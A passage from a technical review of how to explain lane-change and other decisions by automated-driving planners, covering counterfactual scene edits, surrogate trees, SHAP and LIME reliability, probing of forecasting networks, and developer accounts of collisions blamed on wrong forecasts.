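That distinction depends on what people notice, so it doesn't show what the model relied on. With the digit-biased planner, changing another car's speed from 98.21 to 98.23 km/h could reverse the decision. No driver would notice the difference, so the edit counts as an attack by this definition, even though it points to exactly what the planner was using. Moving the lead car closer looks like a proper explanation, but the policy might have responded to something else that changed with it, such as the amount of empty road in the image.

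Testing values close to the edited one is more informative. If the truck in the earlier scene moved left at 97 km/h but not at 96 or 98, the result would be an isolated weak spot. If it moved left at every speed above 95, "it was going too slowly to overtake" would fairly explain why it had stayed in its lane. The same edit should also work in similar scenes, and the count over 33 results tests this for sideways speed. An engineer has reason to repair both kinds of fault, but a passenger would learn nothing about the drive from an isolated weak spot.

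The edited scene may also be impossible on a road. Image generators have placed vehicles beside the road, and PDCF avoids most such errors by changing the positions of vehicles in a list. Samadi and colleagues claim that PDCF guarantees plausible scenes, but their search formula has no term that prevents two cars from overlapping. DRIV-EX checks that each number is within the range of the training data, but Cardiel and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a physically possible scene.

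Their own examples show why, since values that each pass the range check can still conflict with one another. In the scene with the two trucks, the ego vehicle's edited speed is 97.37 km/h, but the description still has it covering 10.18 m in the last 0.4 seconds, which is about 92 km/h. In a result for the vehicle-biased planner, the ego vehicle becomes a truck 4.05 m long, which is shorter than many family cars.

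How much this matters depends on the question. A passenger asking about the road should get a scene that could have happened, so the positions should change along with the speed. An engineer may want the contradictory version because it resembles a faulty speed sensor. In the sideways-speed example, it also reveals that the planner followed the speed value and disregarded the recorded positions, which show almost no drift. A consistent scene would hide this.

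### What another car's speed reveals about a hidden forecast

LC-LLM outputs a path only for the ego vehicle. Suppose that changing only the speed of the car alongside makes the ego vehicle change lanes. This shows that the decision depends on the number given for that speed in scenes like this one, but not that the planner had predicted the car would block the gap and now predicts it will fall back. The digit-biased planner also responds to other cars' speeds, regardless of where those cars are going.

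Editing speed and distance together would be a better test. If a planner uses only its forecast of where the car behind will be in three seconds, an extra 1 m/s of closing speed has the same effect as 3 m less distance. A researcher could apply edits that cancel out, such as 1 m/s faster and 3 m further back. If the decision stayed the same under those edits but changed under edits of the same size that don't cancel out, a hidden forecast would be a reasonable explanation. If it changed under both, the planner would be using the speed in some other way.

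Even a perfect result would leave the content of the forecast unknown, because the constant-speed planner and the give-way planner would both produce it.

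## Simpler models fitted to lane-change decisions

A counterfactual explanation covers only one scene. To learn how a planner behaves across many scenes, an engineer can fit a simpler surrogate model to its decisions and examine that model, as CEMA's designers did with logistic regression.

A readable model helps explain why an automated car changed lanes only if it is fitted to the car's own decisions. Some researchers fit such models, but much of the research explains a classifier instead, a program that sorts scenes into "change lanes" and "keep lane". Some of these studies compute an attribution for the classifier's output, which matters to a passenger only if the car follows that classifier. Others explain a classifier that learned from recordings of human drivers, such as highD. Such a classifier can agree with the car for different reasons.

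### Shapley scores with a different baseline

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a Machine-Learning Lane Change Model With Maximum Entropy Shapley Values*, computed Shapley scores for a lane-change classifier's decisions. They built the classifier with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and they describe its accuracy as high. The scores for a decision add up to the difference between the classifier's output in that scene and a baseline, which is usually its average output. Their contribution concerns this baseline.

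Suppose a classifier gives "keep lane" a probability of 0.90 in some scene. Because lane changes are rare, its average for "keep lane" is 0.97. The scores add up to the difference, −0.07, so together they count against the decision the classifier made. Li and colleagues instead start from the output with maximum entropy, where the classifier is most undecided. With two options, that is a probability of 0.5 for each, so the scores add up to 0.40. The total is now positive for whichever option the classifier prefers.

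They argue that this agrees better with human intuition. That is a claim about plausibility, since only the scores have changed and the classifier is the same. The method is more clearly useful for repairing the classifier. Li and colleagues used the scores to trace wrong predictions to either defects in the model or a shortage of similar examples in the data.

### A commentary on the wrong manoeuvre

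In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) wanted an automated car to explain itself as a driving instructor would. They had an instructor drive a research vehicle through London while saying aloud what he saw and planned. They labelled video frames from the drives and trained a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, to predict the vehicle's action. The forest therefore learned a human instructor's habits, though they present it as an explainer for automated vehicles.

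The forest has five inputs. Three describe what the most important road user is doing in each of three lanes: the vehicle's own, the neighbouring lane with oncoming traffic and the neighbouring lane going the same way. The other two are the traffic light and the vehicle's next action. The data contained 900 frames labelled "move", 800 "stop", 572 "left lane change" and 483 "right lane change". The forest was right on 75 per cent of the test frames, and it did better on stopping and moving than on lane changes. That figure may be too high, because Omeiza and colleagues split individual frames at random, so frames from one lane change could be in both the training and the test data.

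To explain a prediction, the software picks a representative tree from those that voted for the winning action. It reads off the conditions that led to that action, keeps those with the highest Shapley values and turns them into a sentence. For a counterfactual, it finds the nearest branch that ends in a different action and reverses the condition at which the two branches part. It also reports its uncertainty as

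S = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of training examples with action i at the end of the branch. S is 0 if all of them have the same action.

In one scene the vehicle was changing to the right-hand lane, but the forest predicted "move". The software produced the explanation "Traffic light is green on ego's lane, so ego moves straight." This may accurately describe how the forest reached its prediction, but it doesn't explain the vehicle's behaviour, because it gives a reason for something the vehicle didn't do.

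Omeiza and colleagues say they trust this explanation less because its uncertainty score, S, was 0.83, the highest of their four published examples. But the median across the test data was 0.95, so a rule that discarded the less certain half of all explanations would have kept it.

Comparing the prediction with what the vehicle did would have caught this mistake, but not another in which the forest correctly predicted a left lane change with an S of 0. The explanation given was that the vehicle moved left because its next goal was to move right. Omeiza and colleagues attribute this to their data, which left out fixed objects such as the roadside buildings that the lane ran into. The "next action" input is also a problem because they took it from later frames of the same recording, so the software could cite what the driver did afterwards as the reason for the earlier action. An automated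 car could instead supply the plan it had at the time.

Twenty people with British driving licences rated the explanations for three short clips of each action. On average, 14 of the 20 rated an explanation for stopping as correct, while between two and three rated an explanation for a right lane change as correct.

### A surrogate for two robot boats

*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) describes a surrogate that imitated the autonomous software itself, though in boats rather than cars. Two uncrewed vessels surveyed part of the Charles River in Boston, and the software switched each between six behaviours, such as surveying, holding position and avoiding an obstacle. The surrogate was a decision tree with at most 15 leaves (the end points where it gives an answer) and five inputs, including the current objective and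 whether the boat had found an obstacle.

The tree matched the software in about 90 per cent of cases in simulation and 99 per cent on the river. The river test was easier in one respect, because it did not include holding position, which the tree had sometimes confused with other behaviours in simulation.

In one case, the tree gave a false explanation because a boat had already begun its survey but the input that recorded its progress had not yet updated. The tree had used three inputs to reach its prediction. SHAP, applied to the same tree, attributed the prediction only to the current objective and so left out the progress input that had caused the error. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the software was using an internal state that their data did not contain. A lane-change surrogate that has only speeds and gaps would have the same problem if the planner relied on a route or a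 stored forecast.

### Distilling a policy into a tree

For a learned policy that chooses between left, keep and right, a decision tree is the obvious readable surrogate. It asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rear gap is at least 35 m, until it reaches an action. Researchers call the process of fitting one distillation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use an established loop known as DAgger, which for a driving policy would run as follows:

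1. The policy drives in a simulator, and the researchers record the situations it meets.
2. They label each situation with the action that the policy chooses there.
3. They fit a tree to the labelled situations.
4. The tree drives, and they record the situations that it gets into.
5. They label these with the policy's actions, add them to the data and go back to step 3.

The last two steps are needed because a small mistake by the tree can take the car somewhere the policy would never have gone, such as 10 m behind a lorry at full speed. A tree fitted only to the policy's own drives has no examples of what to do there. The loop requires a policy that researchers can query in any situation, so it can't be used with recordings of human drivers.

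Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks as early as 1995. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) describes VIPER, a 2018 method that extracts trees from reinforcement-learning policies in a form that lets researchers check mathematically that the tree follows stated rules.

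A tree that matches its policy closely is often too large to read. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, but the invented planner's rear-gap condition, g − 3c ≥ 20, combines two, so the tree has to approximate a sloping boundary with a series of steps. The table assumes scenes spread evenly over rear gaps from 0 to 60 m and closing speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, with the car ahead always slow enough to justify a lane change.

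| Tree | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| One gap threshold for all closing speeds | 2 | 87.5% |
| Five bands of closing speed, each with its own gap threshold | 10 | 97.5% |
| Ten bands | 20 | 98.75% |
| One question about g − 3c | 2 | 100% |

The 20-leaf tree has ten different gap thresholds, and a reader could easily miss that the planner looks three seconds ahead. The two-leaf tree in the last row makes this much clearer, but only because the researcher thought to give it g − 3c as an input. An "oblique" tree can find such combinations itself, because its questions can use weighted sums of inputs. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) distils neural networks into 15 simpler kinds of policy, including oblique trees.

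Recent results from other fields show the same tension between fidelity and simplicity. For a simulated power grid, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a neural network into a tree with 100 leaves, which chose the same action as the network in 78.3 per cent of test states. For simulated drones, Farooq and Iqbal reached 97.9 per cent, but their trees had about 1,800 or 4,200 questions, depending on the permitted depth. The tasks are too different for these results to show how fidelity changes with tree size. Still, an engineer can study a 100-leaf tree in an afternoon, whereas a tree with 1,800 questions is too large to explain much. Farooq and Iqbal also had to design the inputs, because fidelity was only 78.2 per cent with the drones' raw observations.

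The power-grid tree outperformed the network it imitated, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. The improvement is useful for running the grid but casts doubt on the tree as an explanation of the network, because the tree must have acted differently to get a better result. Dmitruka and Freivalds also measured which inputs each one relied on. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree depended mainly on how the grid's elements were connected. Such measurements can mislead when inputs are correlated, but these fit Rudin's warning that a surrogate can often agree with a model while using different features.

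*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts with large distilled trees, prunes them step by step and merges whatever has become redundant. For cars, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes, for future work, leaving perception to a neural network and using a distilled tree as a safety layer for path planning, so that an auditor could check why a car braked or swerved. The paper's own tree controlled a different system. PDCF distilled highway policies into a small neural network, which a person can't read.

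### What 95 per cent agreement can hide

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 decisions on a motorway and changes lanes in 30 of them. A surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity predicts the policy's decision wrongly 50 times. Those errors can be lane changes the surrogate missed, lane changes it predicted when the policy kept its lane, or a mixture.

| Missed lane changes | False lane changes | Share of real lane changes reproduced | Share of predicted lane changes that were real | Balanced fidelity |
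|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 38% | 97% |
| 15 | 35 | 50% | 30% | 73% |
| 30 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 49% |

All three surrogates have the same overall fidelity, but the one in the last row reproduces no lane changes. A surrogate that always outputs "keep" would have a higher overall fidelity than all three, at 97 per cent. Balanced fidelity, which averages the agreement on lane changes and the agreement on lane keeping, differs between the three.

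A surrogate is guaranteed to reproduce at least half of the lane changes only if its overall fidelity is at least 98.5 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal report 97.9 per cent for their drones, and a lane-change surrogate with that fidelity could still miss 21 of the 30 lane changes.

Researchers can address this problem when they collect the data. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only situations in which at least one power line was above 85 per cent of its limit, so that quiet periods didn't dominate the fit. For a driving policy, the equivalent would be to collect extra situations in which the scores for "left" and "keep" are close. The test also needs some tolerance for timing. A surrogate that starts every lane change half a second late may have the right rule, but a step-by-step comparison would count each late step as an error.

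### Trees of possible futures

Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, build a surrogate tree that covers only the current situation. They simulate many possible futures under the original policy and group them by the actions it takes. Each branch is a sequence of actions with a probability. For a lane change, the tree might show the car keeping its lane for two seconds and then moving left in 70 per cent of the simulated futures, and staying in its lane in the rest.

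This method works less well in an unpredictable environment. Mern and colleagues tested it on a grid where an agent walks towards a goal but sometimes moves in a random direction. When every move went as intended, the tree did as well as the original policy. When moves succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the tree did 4.4 per cent worse, and at 70 per cent it did 8.0 per cent worse. At 50 per cent, both did so badly that the difference meant little. On a motorway, the uncertainty comes from other drivers, and a tree with a limited number of branches has to leave out some of their possible moves.

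In a harder task, planning the order in which cities receive vaccines, the trees scored 1.6 per cent worse than the neural network and a LIME model scored 23.0 per cent worse. The comparison favours the trees, because the original network still chooses among the actions that a tree allows, whereas LIME's formula replaces the network. As with PDCF, the scores measured reward, not fidelity.

This kind of tree previews the car's behavior more than it explains it. It can show a passenger what the car is likely to do next and list typical situations on each branch, but it gives no threshold at which the car would have stayed in its lane.

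### How stable LIME and SHAP are

LIME draws its altered cases at random, so it can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey its many variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and list instability among five recurring faults. The explanation may change when the input changes slightly, when LIME draws a new sample, or when someone reruns the program. A direct test for lane changes would run LIME fifty times on one decision, with new samples and several neighbourhood widths, and count how often the top reason changes. The available measurements come from other subjects and cover only parts of that test.

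Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air or by land and sea. They trained each model 20 times on different portions of the data and compared the five features that SHAP ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists that share three features score 3/7, or 0.43. The two tree-based models were fairly stable when retrained, with average overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76, but one neural network averaged only 0.38. The average overlap between different models was 0.44, although their accuracies were within four percentage points of one another.

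When Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five features SHAP ranked highest with average values, the predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points, against 4.7 for five random features. Replacing LIME's top five had almost as large an effect. SHAP's rankings were therefore not just noise, and the models probably did rely on different features from one another. If the same holds for traffic data, two classifiers trained on the same human drivers could be equally accurate and yield different explanations for the same lane change. The study kept SHAP's settings fixed, so it measures the effect of retraining, not of changing those settings.

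The two methods can also appear to contradict each other. For one shipment, SHAP usually gave the quantity a positive score while LIME gave it a negative one. SHAP compares the actual value with a typical one, while LIME estimates the effect of a slightly larger value. The same could happen with a rear gap of 40 m on a road where the average is 60 m. SHAP would probably give the gap a negative score for moving left, because it is shorter than usual, and LIME would give it a positive score, because each extra metre helps. An engineer who saw only the signs of the scores could draw opposite conclusions from the two methods.

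### Testing a surrogate at the decision boundary

A counterfactual can serve as a test of a surrogate. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, built a system called CLEAR on this idea. It works in five steps:

1. CLEAR changes one input at a time, holding the others fixed, until the original model's decision flips. It records how large each change had to be.
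2. It generates altered cases, 50,000 by default, and keeps about 200 that stretch from the actual case to just beyond the decision boundary.
3. It fits a formula to the model's outputs for those cases and forces the formula to be exact for the actual case. The formula may include squares and products of inputs.
4. It uses the formula to calculate where each input should flip the decision.
5. It compares these calculated changes with the true ones from step 1.

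CLEAR's fidelity score is the share of calculated changes within a set margin of the true ones. This score would have revealed the flaw in the flat line from the earlier sampling example, which matched every decision between 36 and 44 m but gave no threshold for the gap. The line fitted over 30–50 m gives a threshold of 35.6 m, close to the true 35 m.

White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME on five standard data sets, none about driving. The table gives the percentage of flip points each method located within the margin.

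| Data | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, refitted with the true flip points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 26 | 80 | 80 |
| Iris flowers | 30 | 80 | 99.8 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| Credit card default | 12 | 39 | 55 |
| Breast cancer | 14 | 54 | 81 |

The last column needs some caution because there CLEAR adds the true flip points to the data used to fit its formula and is then scored on those same points. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and CLEAR still finds at least twice as many flip points as LIME in every row. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that LIME wasn't designed to locate boundaries. But people do read its numbers as showing how much an input would have to change, and these results are evidence against that reading.

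Ordinary measures of fit did not show how many flip points the formulas missed. On the credit data, LIME's formulas classified over 94 per cent of cases correctly but found 12 per cent of the flip points. In one run on the income data, CLEAR's own formulas classified 98 per cent of cases correctly but found 59 per cent of the flip points.

In these tests, White and d'Avila Garcez gave LIME 15,000 altered cases for each explanation and found that more did not help. Over 20 repetitions with fresh samples, its average scores had margins of less than one percentage point. Individual explanations may have varied more, but chance in the sampling does not explain LIME's low scores. Part of the problem was the location of the samples, because LIME's weighting did not single out the region between the actual case and the boundary. The number of terms in the formula also mattered. On the income data,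 allowing CLEAR 14 terms instead of 8 raised its score from 35 to 80 per cent, but few passengers would want to read a formula that long.

An engineer could apply CLEAR to any planner that scores each action and accepts edited inputs. But because CLEAR changes one input at a time, it treats linked inputs, such as the ego vehicle's speed and the closing speed of the car behind, as independent. A surrogate for the invented planner could therefore match the misleading threshold of 26 m/s and get a perfect score. Using the rear car's speed as the input, and calculating the closing speed from the two cars' speeds, would remove the error.

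## Evidence about what the car expected other vehicles to do

A surrogate can match every threshold of a planner and still contain no information about what the planner forecast. In the motorway example, the ego vehicle moved left in front of a car that was 40 m back and closing at 5 m/s. An investigator may want to know whether the planner forecast that the other driver would yield. At a steady 35 m/s, the car behind covers 105 m in three seconds, which leaves a gap of 25 m. If its driver slows at 1 m/s², it covers 100.5 m, and the gap is 29.5 m. The planner therefore forecast yielding if its predicted position for the car after three seconds was clearly short of 105 m.

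There are three ways to look for such a forecast.

| Route | What it needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logged forecast | Software that makes a separate forecast, and a log that keeps it | What the software forecast for each vehicle | Whether the planner used the forecast |
| Replace the forecast and run the planner again | The software, the recorded inputs and a place to insert a new forecast | Whether the decision depended on the forecast | What the original forecast was, if nobody logged it |
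| Infer the forecast from behaviour | Inputs and decisions | Whether another vehicle affected the decision | The forecast itself, since a different safety margin can produce the same behaviour |

The first two routes work best together, and a planner with readable forecasts, such as IGP2, allows both. Most published experiments use models that make at least one of these routes difficult.

### What a stored forecast can show

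The log has to show which forecasts the planner checked its path against, as well as the forecasts themselves. Suppose the log gives a 70 per cent chance that the driver behind will slow down and a 30 per cent chance that he will hold his speed. It is fair to say that the car expected him to yield, but that expectation made no difference if the planner found its path safe in both cases.

With such a log, an investigator can tell a bad forecast from a bad plan. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software in simulation, evaluates the planner only on the information it received. The planner is at fault if its path runs into a position that the software had forecast for another vehicle. If the path avoids every forecast position and the car still hits something, another part of the system is at fault. The method checks the control stage separately by comparing the planned movement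 with the actual one.

Many wrong forecasts do no harm. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a monitor that looks for harmful forecasting errors, judged by their effect on the planner's cost, the quantity the planner minimises. A 5 m error in the forecast for a lorry on the opposite carriageway may change nothing, while the same error for the car behind in the left lane could determine the manoeuvre.

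Some systems produce a forecast that cannot affect the plan. The driving model in *SV-WAM* (2026) plans a path for the car and can also generate video of what the cameras around it will see next. Its designers blocked the part that produces the path from reading the generated video, and switching off the video part did not change the planning score. An engineer might watch that video, see the car behind drop back, and conclude that the ego vehicle moved left because it expected this. The video could not have caused the decision, although the two might agree because the same network produces both. The block also improved planning. Without it, noise in the video spread into the path, and the best planning score was 88.2, compared with 91.0 with it.

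### Deleting the neighbours

Researchers who have only a forecasting model and its inputs can delete a road user from the scene and see whether the forecast changes. Two early studies did this and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, tested whether forecasting models use information about neighbouring road users. They computed Shapley values for the model's error instead of its output, so a neighbour scored well if including it made the forecast more accurate. On three common data sets, nearly all the credit went to the past movement of the road user whose path the model was forecasting. The most helpful neighbour scored close to zero, about the same as a random road user pasted in from elsewhere. On the driving data set nuScenes, removing every neighbour left the average error of one model, Trajectron++, unchanged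 at 0.49. On recordings of professional basketball, where players constantly react to one another, removing the other players raised the error by 36 per cent.

The models could therefore learn from neighbours, but training on the traffic data had done little to make them do so. Makansi and colleagues warn that a score near zero doesn't prove that neighbours have no influence on the road, since the model may have failed to learn it. Scoring by error can also hide influence on the forecasts. A neighbour that moves the forecast towards the truth in half the scenes and away from it in the other half would score about zero on average, even though it changed every forecast.

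A year later, in *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo found models that responded to road users they should have ignored. Five people watched each 20-second scene from Waymo's public data and marked every road user that might have influenced the recording car. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if any of the five had marked it, and on average only 13 per cent were. They deleted all the others and ran three leading models on the edited scenes.

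Each model proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the best of them and the path that the car really took. The researchers measured sensitivity as

(1/n) · Σ |error after deletion − error before|

where the sum runs over the n scenes. The result was between 7 and 23 cm, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. The average error itself rose much less, from 37.6 to 39.5 cm for the model MultiPath++, because the forecast improved in 43 per cent of scenes. Most scenes hardly changed, but a few changed by more than a metre. In some of them, the models seem to have used parked cars to work out where the road was, even though they also had a map.

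Some of this sensitivity may have been reasonable. Roelofs and colleagues did not expect the labellers to follow chains of influence, so if five cars were queued ahead of the recording car, the labellers would mark only the nearest one. A model that responded to the first car braking would be using good information, but the test would count this as a fault.

### Where those results stand now

Newer models do use information about neighbours. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of five models when they were given all the neighbours in a scene, none of them, or only those that had reduced the error in that scene.

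| Model | Data | Error, all neighbours (m) | Error, no neighbours (m) | Error, helpful neighbours only (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 1.116 | 0.961 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 1.024 | 0.882 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.893 | 0.695 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.841 | 0.667 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 1.221 | 0.912 |

Removing all neighbours raises the error by 6 to 8 per cent on nuScenes and 24 to 28 per cent on the Waymo data. The claim that neighbours contribute almost nothing therefore no longer holds for leading models, although the two studies measured error under different conditions.

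Jost and colleagues put more weight on the last column, arguing that many neighbours make forecasts worse and nearly cancel out the benefit of the helpful ones. The results for QEANet and LAformer fit that claim, but for MTR and EDA the gain from dropping the unhelpful neighbours is under 1 per cent. The researchers also picked the helpful neighbours after seeing what happened, using a related measure of error. That selection would produce some improvement even if the neighbours' effects were partly random.

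Prediction models are still sensitive to irrelevant road users. Using the 2022 labels and the same measure, Jost and colleagues found that deleting irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7 per cent for MTR and 17.0 per cent for EDA. These figures are lower than those of Roelofs and colleagues, but the models and set-ups differ, so the drop may not reflect progress. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) describes a model that tries to identify which road users influence one another and filters out the rest, and reports up to 54 per cent better robustness. The filter that Jost and colleagues tested had a smaller effect, reducing the change in error to 11.6 per cent for MTR and 14.8 per cent for EDA. *ControlledShifts* (2026) uses the 2022 labels for a harder test, which keeps the scenes with the most irrelevant road users out of training and then deletes the irrelevant road users from those scenes.

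The most important result for explanation is that retraining QEANet can change which neighbours help its forecasts. Jost and colleagues trained it five times on the same data from different random starting points. The neighbours that helped differed between the five copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random, although a single copy gave consistent results when run repeatedly. "The forecast depended on the lorry" may therefore be true of the software in the car on the day of a crash but no longer true after the next update, so an investigator has to test the exact version the car was running.

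### Why a vehicle's influence does not reveal its forecast

None of these experiments shows what a model expected the deleted road users to do. In the test by Roelofs and colleagues, the model forecast the path of the recording car itself. Deleting a cyclist might have changed that path, but the change would not show whether the model had expected the cyclist to stop, swerve or carry on.

If the car behind were only 30 m back, both invented planners would keep the ego vehicle in its lane, and both would move left if an investigator deleted that car. Their decisions would change in the same way even though one forecasts a gap of 15 m and the other a gap of 25 m, so the change does not reveal the forecast. In the original scene, with the car 40 m back, deleting it changes neither decision, although both planners had made a forecast for it. An unchanged decision therefore does not mean that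 a planner made no forecast.

The same limit applies when researchers delete a vehicle inside the planner. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) does this with SparseDrive, a planner that keeps a separate set of numbers for each vehicle it detects. The audit sets one vehicle's numbers to zero and re-runs only the planning stage, so the camera images don't need to be edited. This cleanly tests whether that vehicle influenced the path. But the numbers may combine the vehicle's position with its predicted movement, and erasing all of them cannot show which of the two influenced the path.

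### Looking for expected motion inside a network

If a network has no separate forecast, researchers can search its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as "slowing down", from those numbers.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) trained probes on three motion transformers, networks that forecast where road users will go from their recent movement and a map. The probes could identify a road user's type, speed, direction and acceleration. For one network on Waymo's data, they sorted speed into four classes with 94.5 per cent accuracy. The network had already observed the movement these properties describe, so a successful probe shows that it represents how a car has been moving, but not what it forecasts the car will do.

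Taş and Wagner then tested how changing the activations affected the forecasts. They took the activations for fast and slow road users, found the main direction in which the two groups differed, and added a multiple of that direction to the activations for a chosen vehicle. The forecast speed rose or fell almost in proportion to the multiple, with a correlation of 0.99 for changes of up to 50 per cent. In a practical test, they halved the future speeds in the data, which raised the network's error to 3.27 m. Steering its forecasts towards lower speeds reduced the error to 1.17 m without retraining.

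The method controls speed well but is worse at isolating a particular expectation. The directions for "faster", "accelerating" and "vehicle instead of pedestrian" lay within 12 degrees of one another, so adding one mostly adds the other two. Taş and Wagner expected this, since all three are associated with faster movement. In one scene, steering a car towards a higher speed also changed the route the network forecast for it. An investigator who wanted to know whether a decision depended on a forecast of braking, rather than just on low speed, would need directions further apart.

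In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) instead examined the internal activations of a network that plans the automated car's own path. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Groups of these features matched the planned route (left, right or straight on) in 98.3 per cent of scenes, and two groups separated slow driving from fast. However, the planner receives the route and the car's recent movement as inputs, so it is not surprising that the features reflect them.

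The evidence about what the planner detects is weaker. The researchers edited the camera image to turn a traffic light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which features changed. They then strengthened those features by hand. The braking changed in the expected direction 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance, and the correlation between the effects of the two interventions was only 0.17. The features they describe concern the car's own route, speed and braking, not the expected movement of other cars. They are especially unlikely to include a forecast for a car coming up from behind, because this planner has only a front camera.

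### Overwriting the forecast

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closest to answering the investigator's question. The researchers used probes to read where a driving policy expected other vehicles to be on a grid laid over the road. They then overwrote that expectation and checked whether the car's own planned position moved to another square. It did not always move as intended.

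Any large disturbance inside a network can alter its output, so interpreting a change in the plan requires knowing how often a random change of the same size has the same effect. In some failures, the researchers made the vehicles ahead go faster, which should have let the ego vehicle speed up, but a policy trained to copy recorded driving did not change its plan. Several failures of policies trained by reinforcement learning involved difficulty in changing lanes. In other failures, the researchers corrected a wrong forecast and the plan still went wrong. An investigator studying a single lane change therefore couldn't assume that the forecast she had read influenced the plan, and would have to overwrite it in that scene to find out.

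*ForeDrive* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a planner that reads a different kind of forecast, a compressed one of the whole scene at several future moments. The researchers left the planner unchanged and replaced the forecast in 12,147 test scenes. Substituting what really happened raised the planning score by only 0.2 points. Shuffling the future moments into the wrong order left the score at 89.4, so it apparently made no difference whether the forecast showed a car closing in and then dropping back or the reverse. The researchers conclude that the planner uses the forecast as general context and not as a sequence of events.

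The true future is at a disadvantage in this test because the planner was trained on the network's own slightly blurred forecasts. An average over thousands of scenes may also hide a few in which the forecast determined the decision. In most driving, nobody cuts in or yields, so a planner could score well without using forecasts. To explain a lane change, researchers would have to make the same replacement in scenes where a car is coming up in the next lane and count how many decisions changed.

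### Collisions that developers blamed on a forecast

Companies have tied several collisions on public roads to wrong forecasts. The one most like the motorway example happened in Mountain View, California, in February 2016. A Google test car moved sideways to get round some sandbags and hit the side of a city bus approaching from behind. Google said that the car and its test driver had both expected the bus to slow down and let the car in. This was not strictly a lane change, because the car stayed within one wide lane, but it still had to predict whether a vehicle behind would let it in.

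In the next case, on 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's filing, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash*, the bus pulled out of a stop into the car's lane, and the car detected both of its sections. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow down. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward. According to the passage that InsideEVs quotes, the software could assume that the rear section would move with the front, even if the bus was slowing. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reports moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

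The Cruise car had not changed lanes. Cruise updated the software two days later, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 3 April, covers 300 units.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it. The pickup faced backwards and sat at an angle to the tow truck. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) quotes Waymo's filing as saying that the tow truck was "improperly traveling straight" in a shared turning lane. Waymo (2024) attributed both collisions to the cars wrongly predicting the pickup's motion because the two towed and towing vehicles stayed pointed in different directions. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes the fault as arising when a car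 meets a badly aligned towed vehicle ahead, with no lane change involved.

The second collision makes Waymo's explanation more convincing because two cars with the same software made the same mistake in the same situation. A dirty sensor or a badly calibrated camera would probably have affected only one car. The repetition doesn't show whether the mistake was in recognising the towed pickup or in forecasting its path, but Waymo could determine that from its internal records.

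All of these accounts rest on the developers' own logs and analysis. Manufacturers also supply the information in the regulator's documents, so those documents do not independently confirm the accounts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, the form for Cruise's recall, has only "NR" in the field for the cause and mentions the forecasting error under the safety risk.

A company also has some choice about which fault to name. The Cruise car might have stopped in time despite the wrong forecast if it had kept a longer distance from the bus, and the Google car might have waited if it had required more room beside any large vehicle. Blaming the misjudgment of an unusual vehicle suggests a narrow repair, whereas fixing a car that drives too close would change how it drives on every journey. The companies may well have named the right fault. To check, an outsider would need to replace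 the forecast with an accurate one and see whether the same software, with the same margins, avoids the collision.

### What a recorder has to keep

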